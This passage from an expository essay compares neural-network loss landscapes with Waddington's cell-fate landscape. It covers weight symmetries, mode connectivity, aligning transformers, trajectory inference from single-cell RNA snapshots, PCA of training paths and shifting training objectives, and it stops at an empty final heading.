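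The surface in this example never changes, and its minima form a single connected valley floor that includes every mixture of the two inputs. With three weights in each chain, training moves the network from most starting points towards one end of that floor or the other.

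## Whether separate valleys remain when equivalent networks are counted once

Two training runs can end far apart in weight space and still produce equivalent networks. In Boukacem and colleagues' classifier, one run might turn the first memory into a 4 and the second into a 7, while another run does the reverse. If nothing else differs, the two classifiers give the same answer for every image. Before counting valleys, we have to decide which differences between weights matter.

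The units in a hidden layer can trade places as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, because the next layer adds up their contributions and the order of a sum makes no difference. Some networks also allow changes of sign. The nonlinear function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the output alone. A layer of 10 such units therefore has

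10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,628,800 × 1,024 ≈ 3.7 billion

equivalent copies. An Mei Chen, Haw-minn Lu and Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the geometry of these copies in 1993, in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*. They showed that a search could stay inside a wedge that takes up a minute fraction of weight space without missing any function the network can compute.

Other changes that preserve the network's function are continuous. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weights out of it, the network computes the same function, and the same is true for any other positive factor. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that discrete symmetries such as reordering replicate minima without connecting them. A continuous symmetry stretches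 a minimum into a curve or a larger flat region.

The two-weight network has both kinds of symmetry. Multiplying a by t and dividing b by t leaves the product ab unchanged. A positive t moves the network along one of its two curves of minima, and t = −1 moves it to the other curve.

### One bowl, but many speeds

If p = ab is the slope that the two-weight network computes, its loss in function space is

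L = ½(c − p)²

This is the same bowl as for a network with one weight, so the second valley, the saddle and the ridge have gone.

Training still depends on the weights, however. With very small steps, a changes at the rate b(c − p) and b at the rate a(c − p), so

dp/dt = (a² + b²)(c − p)

With c = 1, a network at a = b = 0.1 and one at a = 1, b = 0.01 both have p = 0.01, so they compute the same function and have the same loss. But p rises at a rate of about 0.02 in the first network and 0.99 in the second. At a = b = 0 it doesn't rise at all, even though the bowl slopes at p = 0. So the loss has no saddle when plotted against p, but training can still stall where the saddle was.

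To predict the motion from p, we need one more number, a² − b², which stays constant when the steps are very small. The factor a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4p²). This factor acts like the metric in the models of Rand's school, but the function alone doesn't determine it.

Function space also makes the question of separate valleys too easy, because with squared error, the loss of any network is a bowl when plotted against the network's outputs on the training examples. Training may still not reach the bottom, because the weights may not allow every combination of outputs, and training may get stuck on its way through weight space. The plot also puts all functions that fit the training examples at the same height, including functions that give different outputs on every other input.

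### What flatness can tell us

Counting equivalent networks once affects the proposed link between good performance on new examples and flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made this link in 1997, and later researchers suggested that SGD works well because it finds such minima.

In the two-weight network, the curvature across the valley varies along each curve of minima, but every point computes the same function and so must do equally well on new examples. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this argument for ReLU networks, where rescaling units can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. They concluded that most notions of flatness can't directly explain generalization.

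Curvature still matters in training, because the learning rate limits how sharp a minimum the network can settle in. It helps determine which of the parameter settings that compute the same function training reaches, but it is a property of the setting rather than the function. The LLC avoids this particular problem, since it is ½ everywhere on the curve.

One way to count equivalent networks once is to put each network in a standard form before measuring. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) rescaled every hidden unit so that its incoming weights had length 1, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. When comparing two networks, they also reordered the units of one to match the other. They then collected solutions from three training methods: ordinary SGD with momentum, a variant designed to find flat minima, and training from a deliberately bad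 starting point that leads to poor generalization.

After these corrections, the flatter solutions generalized better and lay closer together, with smaller barriers between them. This is better evidence for the old idea than raw curvature could give. But the three training methods differ in more than the flatness they produce, so the correlation doesn't establish that flatness causes better generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds to this doubt by showing that both sharp and flat models could generalize perfectly on its synthetic tasks.

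### How the copies join up

A loss barrier is the rise in loss on a path between two trained networks, usually measured from the average loss of the two ends. In 2018, two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, found that a path with almost no barrier can usually join independently trained networks if the path is allowed to bend. This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution that training finds.

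The network with two pairs of weights, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, shows why the bend matters. With c = 1, suppose one run ends with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero, and another ends with a₂ = b₂ = 1 and the other weights at zero. Halfway along the straight line between them, every weight is ½, so the network computes a slope of ½ instead of 1 and the loss is 0.125. But the loss stays at zero on the curved path described earlier, where one pair compensates for changes in the other. Swapping the two pairs in one of the networks is a simpler way to remove the barrier, because the two runs then have identical weights.

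When a network has just enough units to reach zero loss, its reordered copies are isolated points. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved that adding one unit to each layer connects all these copies into a single continuous set.

The extra unit works like the empty square in a sliding puzzle. While its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change freely, so they can be made to match those of unit A. A's outgoing weights can then be moved gradually to the extra unit without changing the output. This leaves unit A idle, so it can replace unit B in the same way. Repeating these moves can put the units in any order while the loss stays at zero.

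Extra units can also provide a way downhill from a point where training would otherwise stop, as Thériault found in dense associative memories. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that the landscape of a wide, fully connected network contains the critical points of every narrower one. Replacing a unit with two copies and dividing its outgoing weights between them turns a critical point of the narrower network into a critical point of the wider one with the same output. In one example, a network with two hidden units had stopped at a minimum. After one split, the matching point in a three-unit network had a downhill direction, and after another split it had two.

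Training seems to pass near such points. Zhang and colleagues trained a 400-unit network on images of handwritten digits and examined it where the loss had almost stopped falling. Apart from those with very small weights, its units had formed 58 groups, each with similar incoming weights. They replaced each group with a single unit and briefly trained the resulting 58-unit network. Its loss levelled off at the same value, and its predictions matched the original's on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. A valley that would trap a narrow network may therefore only slow the training of a wide one.

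### Funnels instead of branches

Chemists can map a landscape without drawing a slice of it. *Perspective* (2017), an article on energy landscapes for machine learning, explains how the method carries over to neural networks. Researchers list the minima and the transition states between them, which are saddles with exactly one downhill direction. They then draw a tree whose tips are the minima, with two branches meeting at the height of the barrier between them. If most minima lead down to one lowest region over small barriers, the landscape is called a funnel.

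Verpoort et al. (2020), in *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, mapped loss landscapes in this way. They found funnels when networks were shallow or data were plentiful. With deep networks and little data, there were more minima, but these had similar losses and low barriers between them. They contrast this with glasses, whose energy landscapes have valleys within valleys that can trap a system for a long time.

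In a funnel, paths that start apart come together on the way down, which is almost the reverse of Waddington's drawing. The funnel shape helps explain why SGD rarely gets stuck at a high loss. The minima at the bottom may still behave differently, because two networks can have equal losses and make different mistakes.

### Aligning transformers

A stricter test is whether the loss stays low along a straight line between two networks. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), such a line typically crosses a barrier in the raw weights, but accounting for symmetries often reveals a straight path without one. A stronger conjecture from 2021 holds that all the solutions SGD finds lie in one basin once their units are suitably reordered.

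Transformers have more symmetries, so reordering neurons isn't enough to match all equivalent networks. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. If we first rewrite the normalization layers in a suitable form, we can rotate the coordinates of this list without changing the output, provided we also rotate every set of weights that reads from or writes to it. We can also swap attention heads, or change the matrices inside each head in ways that cancel out.

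Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these symmetries to align small image and language models trained from different random starts. They first matched parts with similar weights, then used gradient descent to adjust the alignment so that blends of the two models had low loss. For the language model, reordering alone reduced the barrier from 4.35 to 1.58, and allowing rotations reduced it to 0.41. The barrier vanished for image models trained on CIFAR-10.

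In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied a similar method to much larger models. They adjusted both models instead of holding one fixed, and evaluated the language models on Wikipedia text.

| Pair of models | Barrier in raw weights | Barrier after alignment | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
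| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| LLaMA-type models, 1.8 billion weights | 7.50 | 0.55 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

In each pair of Pythia models, one was trained on the full dataset and the other on a version without duplicates. The 1.8-billion-weight models were trained on two different text collections. Most of the apparent distance between these models therefore came from how their weights were arranged.

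The remaining barriers are probably more important than they look, though. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. For the larger Pythia pair, perplexity was about 13 at both ends of the aligned path. It fell to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, rose to 15.7 in the middle, and fell to 9.8 near the other end before rising again. The blends near the ends did better than either original model, presumably because Li and Shen had tuned the alignment on the same kind of text. Measured from those dips, the barrier in loss is about 0.48, rather than the 0.18 measured from the ends.

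The blended models had also lost abilities. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia model with 1 billion weights scored 83.9%, a blend of the aligned pair scored 64.4%, and a blend of the unaligned pair scored 35.5%. A low barrier on Wikipedia text evidently doesn't guarantee a low barrier on every task.

A remaining barrier, however, may only mean that the search missed a better alignment. In the smaller Pythia pair, adjusting one model left a barrier of 0.27, while adjusting both left 0.18. Li and Shen proved that the two procedures can reach exactly the same alignments, so the extra 0.09 came from a failure of the search. Part of OLMo's 1.53 could have the same cause.

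Aligning networks in pairs also doesn't show that they all lie in one valley. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports a test with three networks, A, B and C. If all three lay in one valley, reordering the neurons of A and B to match C should also have matched A and B to each other. But the barrier between A and B stayed much higher than it did after aligning those two directly. It fell as the networks became wider, so a single valley may describe very wide networks well. For narrower ones, the remaining barrier could be due to the matching method.

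### Solutions that work differently

The best evidence for separate valleys comes from networks that solve the same task by different means. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image and used the box's position to indicate the correct label. Classifiers trained on these images learned to rely on the box. Classifiers trained without boxes relied on the image itself and still did well when a box was present, so both kinds were good solutions for the images with boxes. When Lubana and colleagues moved the boxes to random positions, only the classifiers that relied on them failed.

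Curved paths of low loss between the two kinds of classifier were easy to find, but the straight line between them had a barrier even after their neurons were reordered. Lubana and colleagues argue that a barrier that remains after accounting for symmetries means that two networks use different mechanisms. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites similar evidence from Juneja and colleagues, who found that language models without a straight low-loss path between them had different strategies for generalizing.

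The results for transformers weaken this argument a little, because Lubana and colleagues corrected only for reordering, and a wider set of symmetries might have lowered the barrier. But their classifiers were ResNets, image networks for which reordering has usually been enough. Moving the boxes also revealed the difference in behaviour directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the barrier.

The earlier network whose two inputs are always equal during training reproduces their result. With one pair of weights for each input, the barrier between the solution that uses only the first input and the one that uses only the second is again 0.125 along the straight line and zero along the curve. But swapping the pairs no longer gives an equivalent network, because it changes which input the network uses.

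Two networks can work in different ways even if a straight path at zero loss connects them. In each solution, one pair of weights is idle. If we set the idle pair's b to 1 and keep its a at zero, neither network's output changes. On the straight line between the two networks, b₁ and b₂ now stay at 1 while a₁ falls from 1 to 0 and a₂ rises from 0 to 1. Because a₁ + a₂ is always 1, the loss stays at zero and the barrier disappears, although the networks still rely on different inputs.

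### What should count as a valley

In Waddington's drawing, each valley traps the ball and represents a single fate. In a loss landscape, valleys and functions need not match one to one. The two-weight network has two separate curves of minima that represent the same function, while the network with two inputs has a connected valley floor that contains many functions.

It seems better to group trained networks by what they do, including on inputs that the training data left out, and then check whether training moves networks between the groups. By this standard, the two-weight network has one valley. The networks in *Patterning* that counted brackets have a different fate from those that checked nesting, whether or not a low path joins them. Barriers still matter because they affect how easily noise can carry a network from one group to another. The slope of the surrounding ground also matters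 because it can send most runs to the ends of a connected valley floor, as it did in the network with two chains of three weights.

Whether two networks count as equivalent depends on the inputs used to compare them. Lubana and colleagues' two kinds of classifier differ only when the boxes in the images are moved, so they are interchangeable for a user whose images always have correctly placed boxes. A claim that two networks share a valley should therefore specify the inputs on which they agree.

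Biologists also have to decide which differences between cells to ignore. A dividing cell goes through large changes in gene activity without changing its type. In female mammals, each cell switches off most of one of its two X chromosomes, chosen more or less at random early in development. Two neighbouring skin cells can therefore use different copies of hundreds of genes and still both be skin cells. This is a little like reordering the units of a network, except that the two chromosomes are seldom identical. In a tortoiseshell cat, one carries a gene variant for orange fur and the other doesn't, which produces the patches of orange and black. The pigment cells in both patches are the same type, but someone studying coat colour would want to tell them apart. Algebra gives an exact list of the changes to a network that don't affect its output, but biologists have no such list for cells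 and have to judge from what the cells do.

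## Whether a landscape can be recovered from snapshots

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, but it destroys the cell, so biologists can't use it to follow a cell from start to finish. This makes it harder to judge cells by what they do. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis*, even a time series samples different cells at each time point, and nothing links a cell in one sample to a cell in the next. Researchers have to infer the cells' paths, and any underlying landscape, from changes in the whole population.

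### Why the density of cells is not enough

If ρ is the density of cells at each state x, it changes at the rate

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv) + D∇²ρ + gρ

Here v is the drift, the average velocity that gene regulation gives a cell. D is the strength of the noise, and g is the rate of cell division minus the rate of cell death. A snapshot measures ρ, and a series of snapshots also gives the left side of the equation. Neither measures v, D or g separately.

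Suppose D = 1 and a steady-state population has a bell-shaped density along one axis, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each row of this table fits the snapshot exactly.

| Drift v | Net growth g | The ground under the cells |
|---|---|---|
| −x | 0 | A valley that pulls cells to the middle |
| 0 | 1 − x² | Flat, with cells dividing in the middle and dying at the edges |
| x | 2(1 − x²) | A hill that pushes cells outwards, with faster division at the top to replace them |

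A researcher who ignored division and death would draw a valley in all three cases.

Drift and noise are hard to separate even when the population is changing. Suppose the variance of a bell-shaped population centred on zero grows steadily from 1 to 2 in one unit of time. Noise with D = ½ and no drift would do this, but so would a drift that carries every cell outwards with no noise. The two cases have the same density at every moment. However, a cell that starts at x = 1 always ends at about 1.41 under drift alone, while under noise alone it has a 16% chance of ending to the left of zero. If the two sides are different fates, we can't tell from the snapshots whether that cell had already committed to one.

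*Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues, 2018) lists two further problems. Circulation can leave the density unchanged, as in the rotation example earlier. Cells may also have lasting features that affect their fate but don't appear in their RNA, such as how their DNA is packed or where they sit in the tissue. Better algorithms and larger samples can't remove these limits.

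Weinreb and colleagues therefore chose assumptions that leave only one answer. They assumed there were no hidden features and no circulation, which makes the drift the slope of a potential, and took D and g from outside the snapshot. Their method, population balance analysis, links each cell to its nearest neighbours in gene activity and calculates the chance of moving from one to another. It then uses these chances to estimate how likely each cell is to reach each fate.

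With 200 simulated cells on a forked slope, the correlation between estimated and true fate probabilities was about 0.96. When D and g were wrong by up to a factor of five, the correlation could fall to about 0.77, but the estimated order of the cells in time remained accurate. In a simulated gene circuit that oscillated before settling, the method failed to predict the fates of uncommitted cells.

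They then applied it to 3,803 mouse blood progenitors, using growth rates estimated from earlier literature. For 12 cell populations whose fates other laboratories had measured, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.91, after they excluded one population whose older measurements were in doubt. A model without circulation can therefore make useful predictions about blood, even though the snapshot could not rule out circulation.

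### Matching one population to the next

Waddington-OT, which Geoffrey Schiebinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses optimal transport to match the cells in each snapshot to those in the next. Optimal transport finds the way of rearranging one distribution into another that minimizes a total, here typically the sum of squared differences in gene activity between matched cells. Suppose two cells are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the next snapshot has cells at 1 and 2. Moving both cells by 1 gives a total of 2, while leaving one in place and moving the other by 2 gives 4. Optimal transport therefore gives the first option, though the data don't rule out the second.

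In practice, each early cell can have several predicted descendants, to allow for chance. The method also lets the total assigned to each cell vary, because cells divide and die at different rates, as *Direct specification of lymphatic endothelium from mesenchymal progenitors* explains. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, and a later sample is 80% A and 20% B. If all cells divide equally often, some B cells must have turned into A cells. But if each A cell has produced four descendants and each B cell only one, no cell has changed type.

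That study had no clear information about growth rates and started by treating them as uniform. *Cellular population dynamics shape the route to human pluripotency* instead estimated rates of division and death from the activity of genes involved in each. This helps, but errors in these estimates can be mistaken for cells changing fate.

Schiebinger and colleagues used Waddington-OT to study mouse fibroblasts, which are connective-tissue cells, as they were reprogrammed into stem cells. According to *Gateway analysis reveals transient molecular programs at cell-fate transitions*, the dataset contains more than 330,000 cells, sampled every half day over 18 days in two growth media. The inferred route to stem cells had a narrow bottleneck. About 40% of cells were on the route at day 8.5, but by days 10 to 11 only about 1% remained on it in one medium and 10% in the other.

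To test the method, Schiebinger and colleagues held back the data from one time point and predicted its population from the samples just before and after it. This is a good test of how the population changes but a weaker test of the paths of individual cells, since different paths can produce the same population at every moment.

Under stronger assumptions, the paths can be recovered. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (Lavenant and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a class of random processes in which the drift is the slope of a potential, which may change over time, and the strength of the noise is known. *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems* (Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues, 2021) also assumes a Waddington landscape, and extends optimal transport to a single snapshot of a population in equilibrium. If cells do move on a landscape,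 these methods can estimate its shape. They can't test whether cells move on one, because they assume it.

### Checking inferred paths against family trees

Lineage tracing provides some of the missing information about individuals. Biologists insert a random stretch of DNA, called a barcode, into each cell, and all of the cell's descendants inherit it. They can then sequence some members of a family early, to see roughly where the family started, and others late, to see where it ended up.

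Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, did this with several thousand families of mouse blood cells, grown in dishes and sampled on days 2, 4 and 6. They also grew sister cells separately and found that their fates matched more often than their early gene activity could explain. Some lasting feature that sequencing did not detect was therefore already influencing the cells' fates. Population balance analysis has to assume that no such feature exists.

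The team also used the families to test methods that work from snapshots, including population balance analysis and Waddington-OT. Cells committed to a fate earlier than the methods detected. A landscape inferred from RNA can therefore show a ball at a point before the valleys divide, when the valley it will enter is already largely settled.

A barcode added once shows which cells share an ancestor, but not the order in which their lineages split. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* used PEtracer, a system that keeps adding heritable marks as cells divide, to reconstruct family trees from more than 1.4 million cells in 16 mouse embryos. It resolved about 75% of the divisions. The trees were very similar between embryos, as Waddington's idea of canalization would suggest.

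A family tree still doesn't record the ancestors' gene activity. Zhou and colleagues point out that lineage tracing by sequencing destroys the cells it measures, so it can't profile both a cell and its descendants. Live-cell sequencing, which samples a cell's RNA without killing it, might solve this problem. The tree can also contain errors because unrelated cells can acquire the same mark by chance.

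### How researchers test newer methods

Few newer methods have had a test as demanding as the one with barcoded families. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Bayesian computation for inferring Waddington landscapes from single-cell data*, fitted a model of four stem cell factors by simulating it with many different constants and keeping those whose output resembled the data. The data were themselves simulated, with 300 cells at ten time points generated by the same model using known constants. The method could recover constants from these data if it compared populations in a suitable way. This shows the fitting works when the equations are right, but real cells may follow different equations.

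Wang, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Learning the Energy Landscapes of Dynamical Systems via Energetic Variational Optimal Transport*, recovered a simulated surface with three wells from a changing density. The recovered surface closely matched the true one when the starting population covered all three wells. They assumed that a potential exists and held the noise fixed, which removes two of the main ambiguities. In data on Alzheimer's disease, they found two wells in the levels of the proteins amyloid-β and tau, one for people with normal cognition and one for people with the disease, but they had no known surface to check this result against.

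Other tests compare one inference with another. *scPD* describes software that can work without measurements of population size, and reports that the resulting landscapes are close to those from the full model. *Gateway analysis* compares its results with fate probabilities that Waddington-OT had calculated from the same cells. Such agreement is reassuring, but two methods that share a wrong assumption can also share the resulting error. Predicting the outcome of new signal schedules was a harder test, used for the landscapes fitted to stem cells and the neural tube.

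### Training leaves a record of its path

An engineer can save a network's weights at every step of training, along with anything else the optimizer stores, so there is no need to infer the network's path from snapshots of other networks. The terms of the balance equation are also available. The loss and the training rule give the drift, the differences between batches give the noise, and g is zero because networks in ordinary training don't divide or die.

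An engineer can also copy a checkpoint a hundred times and continue each copy with different batches. The share of copies that reach each outcome directly estimates the fate probabilities that biologists have to infer. To restart a run exactly, the engineer needs the optimizer's stored values and the run's place in the data as well as the weights.

Storage costs limit how many checkpoints can be saved. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so saving all 143,000 steps of a Pythia run would take about 2,000 terabytes. The public Pythia models have 154 checkpoints each. The cost of training also limits the number of runs, so researchers seldom train more than a few copies of a large network, whereas a blood sample contains thousands of cells.

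Weights also make poor coordinates. A gene has the same name in every cell, but the weight in a given position can serve different functions in two networks, because their hidden units can be in a different order. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing each checkpoint by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, but they still have to reduce this very long list of numbers to a few dimensions before they can plot it.

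The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which produced the two-direction plots described earlier. It ranks directions, called components, by how much the checkpoints vary along them. Hoogland and colleagues applied it to the outputs of the two small transformers in which they had found stages. They called the method essential dynamics, a term from the study of molecular motion. For each network, they plotted the checkpoints along the first three components as a smooth curve and looked for features in its shape.

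### Curves that a random walk can produce

A high-dimensional random walk also gives a smooth curve in such plots. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explains why. In a space with many dimensions, each random step is almost at right angles to all the others. After 100 steps of length 1, the walk is therefore almost exactly 10 units from where it began, and the same holds for any other stretch of 100 steps. Because the distances between all points on the path are nearly fixed in advance, the path's shape is too.

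PCA turns this shape into a series of cosine waves. Component k contains k half-waves, and its share of the variance is

6/(π²k²)

The parabola described earlier is the first wave plotted against the second. The shares of variance are also close to those Hoogland and colleagues reported.

| Component | Ideal random walk | Language model | Regression network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 56% | 65% |
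| Second | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The comparison is rough because the formula assumes steps of equal average size and evenly spaced checkpoints. But it still shows that a few components can account for most of the variance even when there is no simple landscape.

A random walk in a bowl can give similar plots. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added a pull towards a minimum and found that, in many dimensions, the walk moves outwards until the pull balances the noise. It then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the minimum and practically never returns to it. If each step removes 1% of the distance to the minimum, that distance is about seven step lengths. When the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the shallow directions eventually dominate the plot.

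They also examined ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. Its path in the middle of training closely resembled a random walk, except that the first component was larger. This suggests that the network also drifted in a consistent direction for long periods.

Hoogland and colleagues looked for sudden turns in their curves, and for places where a curve briefly moved as if orbiting a fixed point, rather than relying on the curves' overall shape. They counted such an event only if it occurred at the same time in the plots of every pair of the three components. In the language model, they found two events, near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the stage boundaries they had identified with the LLC at steps 6,500 and 17,000. The other two LLC boundaries had no matching event.

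Requiring a match in every plot offers some protection, because an ideal random walk would not pass. The parabola has only one such point, halfway through the walk, when the plot of the first component against the third is almost straight. But real curves are noisy, and smoothing could create false matches. A stronger control would be to generate random walks with the same step sizes and checkpoints as the real runs and apply the same procedure to them.

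A later version of the study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's work as a warning about such plots and uses only the LLC to mark the boundaries between stages.

### Comparing many runs

A path shared by many networks is harder to explain as a random walk, because independent walks in a large space head in unrelated directions. Jialin Mao and colleagues reported such a path in 2024, after training about 2,300 networks with different architectures, sizes, optimizers and starting weights on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to the possible labels and found that the checkpoints lay close to one surface with only a few dimensions. Larger networks moved along much the same surface as smaller ones, but faster. Architecture affected the path more than the other choices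 did.

Some of this agreement is to be expected. Most networks begin by giving every label a similar probability and end by giving the correct label nearly all the probability, so their paths start and end in similar places. Mao and colleagues therefore also started some networks from very different predictions, and these joined a similar route to the solution. This is good evidence of a common valley in the space of predictions, but it doesn't show that the networks used the same internal mechanisms, since many mechanisms can give the same probabilities.

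In 2023, Michael Hu, Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and Kyunghyun Cho summarised each checkpoint with statistics that don't depend on the order of the hidden units, such as the average size and spread of its weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which treats training as a series of jumps between a few unobserved states. In some tasks, runs could take different routes through these states, and runs that passed through certain "detour" states took longer to reach a solution. Changing the architecture could remove or create detours.

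The resulting diagrams resemble the layouts of Rand's school, with states joined by possible transitions. However, a hidden Markov model divides even a smooth path into separate states, so finding states doesn't show that training has resting points. The model also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, much as population balance analysis does for cells.

These comparisons require many runs with saved checkpoints, and few groups can afford to train large models repeatedly. In 2021, Thibault Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT, with intermediate checkpoints for five of them. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, which adds nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with about 7,000 new checkpoints in total. They found that performance,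 internal representations of language and the phases of training developed very consistently across runs, with a few outliers.

This is compatible with the finding of Baherwani and colleagues that single abilities appeared at very different times in different runs. A broad measure averages over many abilities, so it can follow the same curve in every run even if the timing of each ability varies. Whether development looks orderly therefore depends on what researchers measure, as it does with cells.

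Even ten runs can miss a fork. If each run has a one in ten chance of taking a rare route, there is a 35% chance that none will take it. Researchers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

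## What happens when the training data or objective changes

A training run has a single loss landscape only if its data and objective stay the same, which is rarely true of large language models. Developers usually begin with a broad mix of text, move to a smaller and cleaner selection, then train on example answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. Each change replaces the loss landscape, and the network starts on the new one with the weights it already had.

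If the loss depends on time as well as on the weights, then with very small steps it changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² + ∂L/∂t

The first term is the effect of the network's own movement, which can only lower the loss. The second is how fast the ground rises or sinks at the network's current position. If the ground rises faster than the network descends, the loss increases even though every step is downhill. For a loss that averages over examples, L = Σ pᵢℓᵢ, the second term is Σ (dpᵢ/dt)ℓᵢ, so the ground rises when training shifts towards examples on which the network does badly. A jump in the loss after a change of data therefore does not mean that training has gone wrong.

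### Lag behind a moving minimum

Suppose the loss is a bowl whose lowest point moves at a constant speed v:

L = ½h(w − vt)²

The weight w moves at the rate h(vt − w), so it falls behind vt until the gap reaches v/h. It then keeps pace, and the loss stays at v²/(2h).

With v = 0.1 and a curvature h of 1, the weight settles 0.1 behind the minimum, where the loss is 0.005. If h is only 0.01, the gap is 10, the loss is 0.5, and the gap takes about 100 times as long to build up. The weight therefore lags most in flat directions. A drawing of the bowl at one moment would show the weight partway up the side, but not that it will stay there for as long as the bowl keeps moving.

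The weights can also retain the effects of an earlier surface. When the weights of the two-weight network are equal and close to zero, they grow or shrink at a rate of about c. Training for a time T at c = −1 shrinks them by a factor of about e^T, and after a switch to c = 1 they need another T to regain their starting size. Starting from a = b = 0.1 with c = 1, the network reaches half its target of 1 in about 2.3 units of time. If it first spends 5 units at c = −1, it needs about 7.3 units after the switch.

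The landscape after the switch is the same in both cases. The whole delay comes from where the earlier training left the weights. (The calculation assumes that the weights are exactly equal. Any difference between them would grow while c = −1, and the network would eventually learn to multiply by −1 instead.)

### Cells on a moving surface

Signals in an embryo rise and fall while its cells develop. Cells also reshape one another's landscapes. *Environmental and cell-cell signaling shape developmental trajectories across morphogenetic landscapes* (Hareesh and Sinha, 2026) includes this effect in a model of neighbouring cells.

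Verd and colleagues studied how a simulated cell moves when its landscape changes. They altered the constants of their two-gene circuit in small steps, recalculated the quasi-potential at each step, and let the cell move a little each time. They found four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the landscape does | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | The cell's attractor disappears | It moves to another attractor, often after a delay |
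| Pursuit | The cell's attractor moves | It follows, and may never catch up |
| Capture after a bifurcation | A new attractor appears and its basin spreads | It changes course when the edge of the basin passes it |
| Capture without a bifurcation | An existing ridge moves | It changes course when the ridge passes it |

A cell can reverse direction during a pursuit. When the team reduced the outside activation of both genes, one attractor moved back past the cell, and the cell turned around to follow it, so the level of one protein rose and then fell. Verd and colleagues suggest that the brief pulses of gap gene activity in fruit fly embryos arise this way.

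A capture without a bifurcation is easy to miss, because the landscape has the same number of attractors before and after. In one simulation, the cell's path crossed itself, which can't happen on a fixed landscape because a cell in a given state always moves on in the same way. Verd and colleagues warn that their list may be incomplete, since more complicated circuits could behave in other ways.

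Changing c can't cause a capture in the two-weight network. With very small steps, the sum a + b never changes sign, however c varies, so the network never crosses the line a + b = 0. A capture can happen if the learning rates change during training. If an engineer made b learn four times as fast as a, as in the earlier example, but did so partway through the run, the ridge could move past the network, which would then descend to the other curve of minima.

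The flowering plant *Arabidopsis* provides measurements from a real tissue, its growing tip, which first produces leaves and later switches to flowers. A protein called AP2 holds flowering back, while SOC1 and FUL promote it, and each side represses the other. A signal that strengthens with the plant's age favours flowering. *Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis* reports that in plants given 16 hours of light a day, AP2 fell quickly from day 7 to day 10, slowly until day 14, and then quickly again until day 17, when flower buds appeared.

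The team attributes the slow period to the delay described earlier, in which a system slowly crosses the place where its valley has just disappeared. In simulations with a single valley that shifted as the plant aged, the decline could slow but did not speed up again.

The slow period lasted longer in mutants. AP2 was gone by day 19 in plants without working FUL, day 24 in plants without SOC1, and day 26 in plants without either. In the model, losing these proteins raises the age signal needed to remove the leaf-making valley. The signal eventually levels off, so it exceeds the new threshold by a smaller margin, and the crossing takes longer.

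The agreement is qualitative, because the team rescaled time in the model to compare it with the data. They also had to assume that AP2 represses its own gene to explain a temporary rise in AP2 in the double mutant. They have not yet tested whether a plant keeps flowering when the signal falls back below the threshold. If it does, that would be more direct evidence of two valleys.

### Training on a schedule

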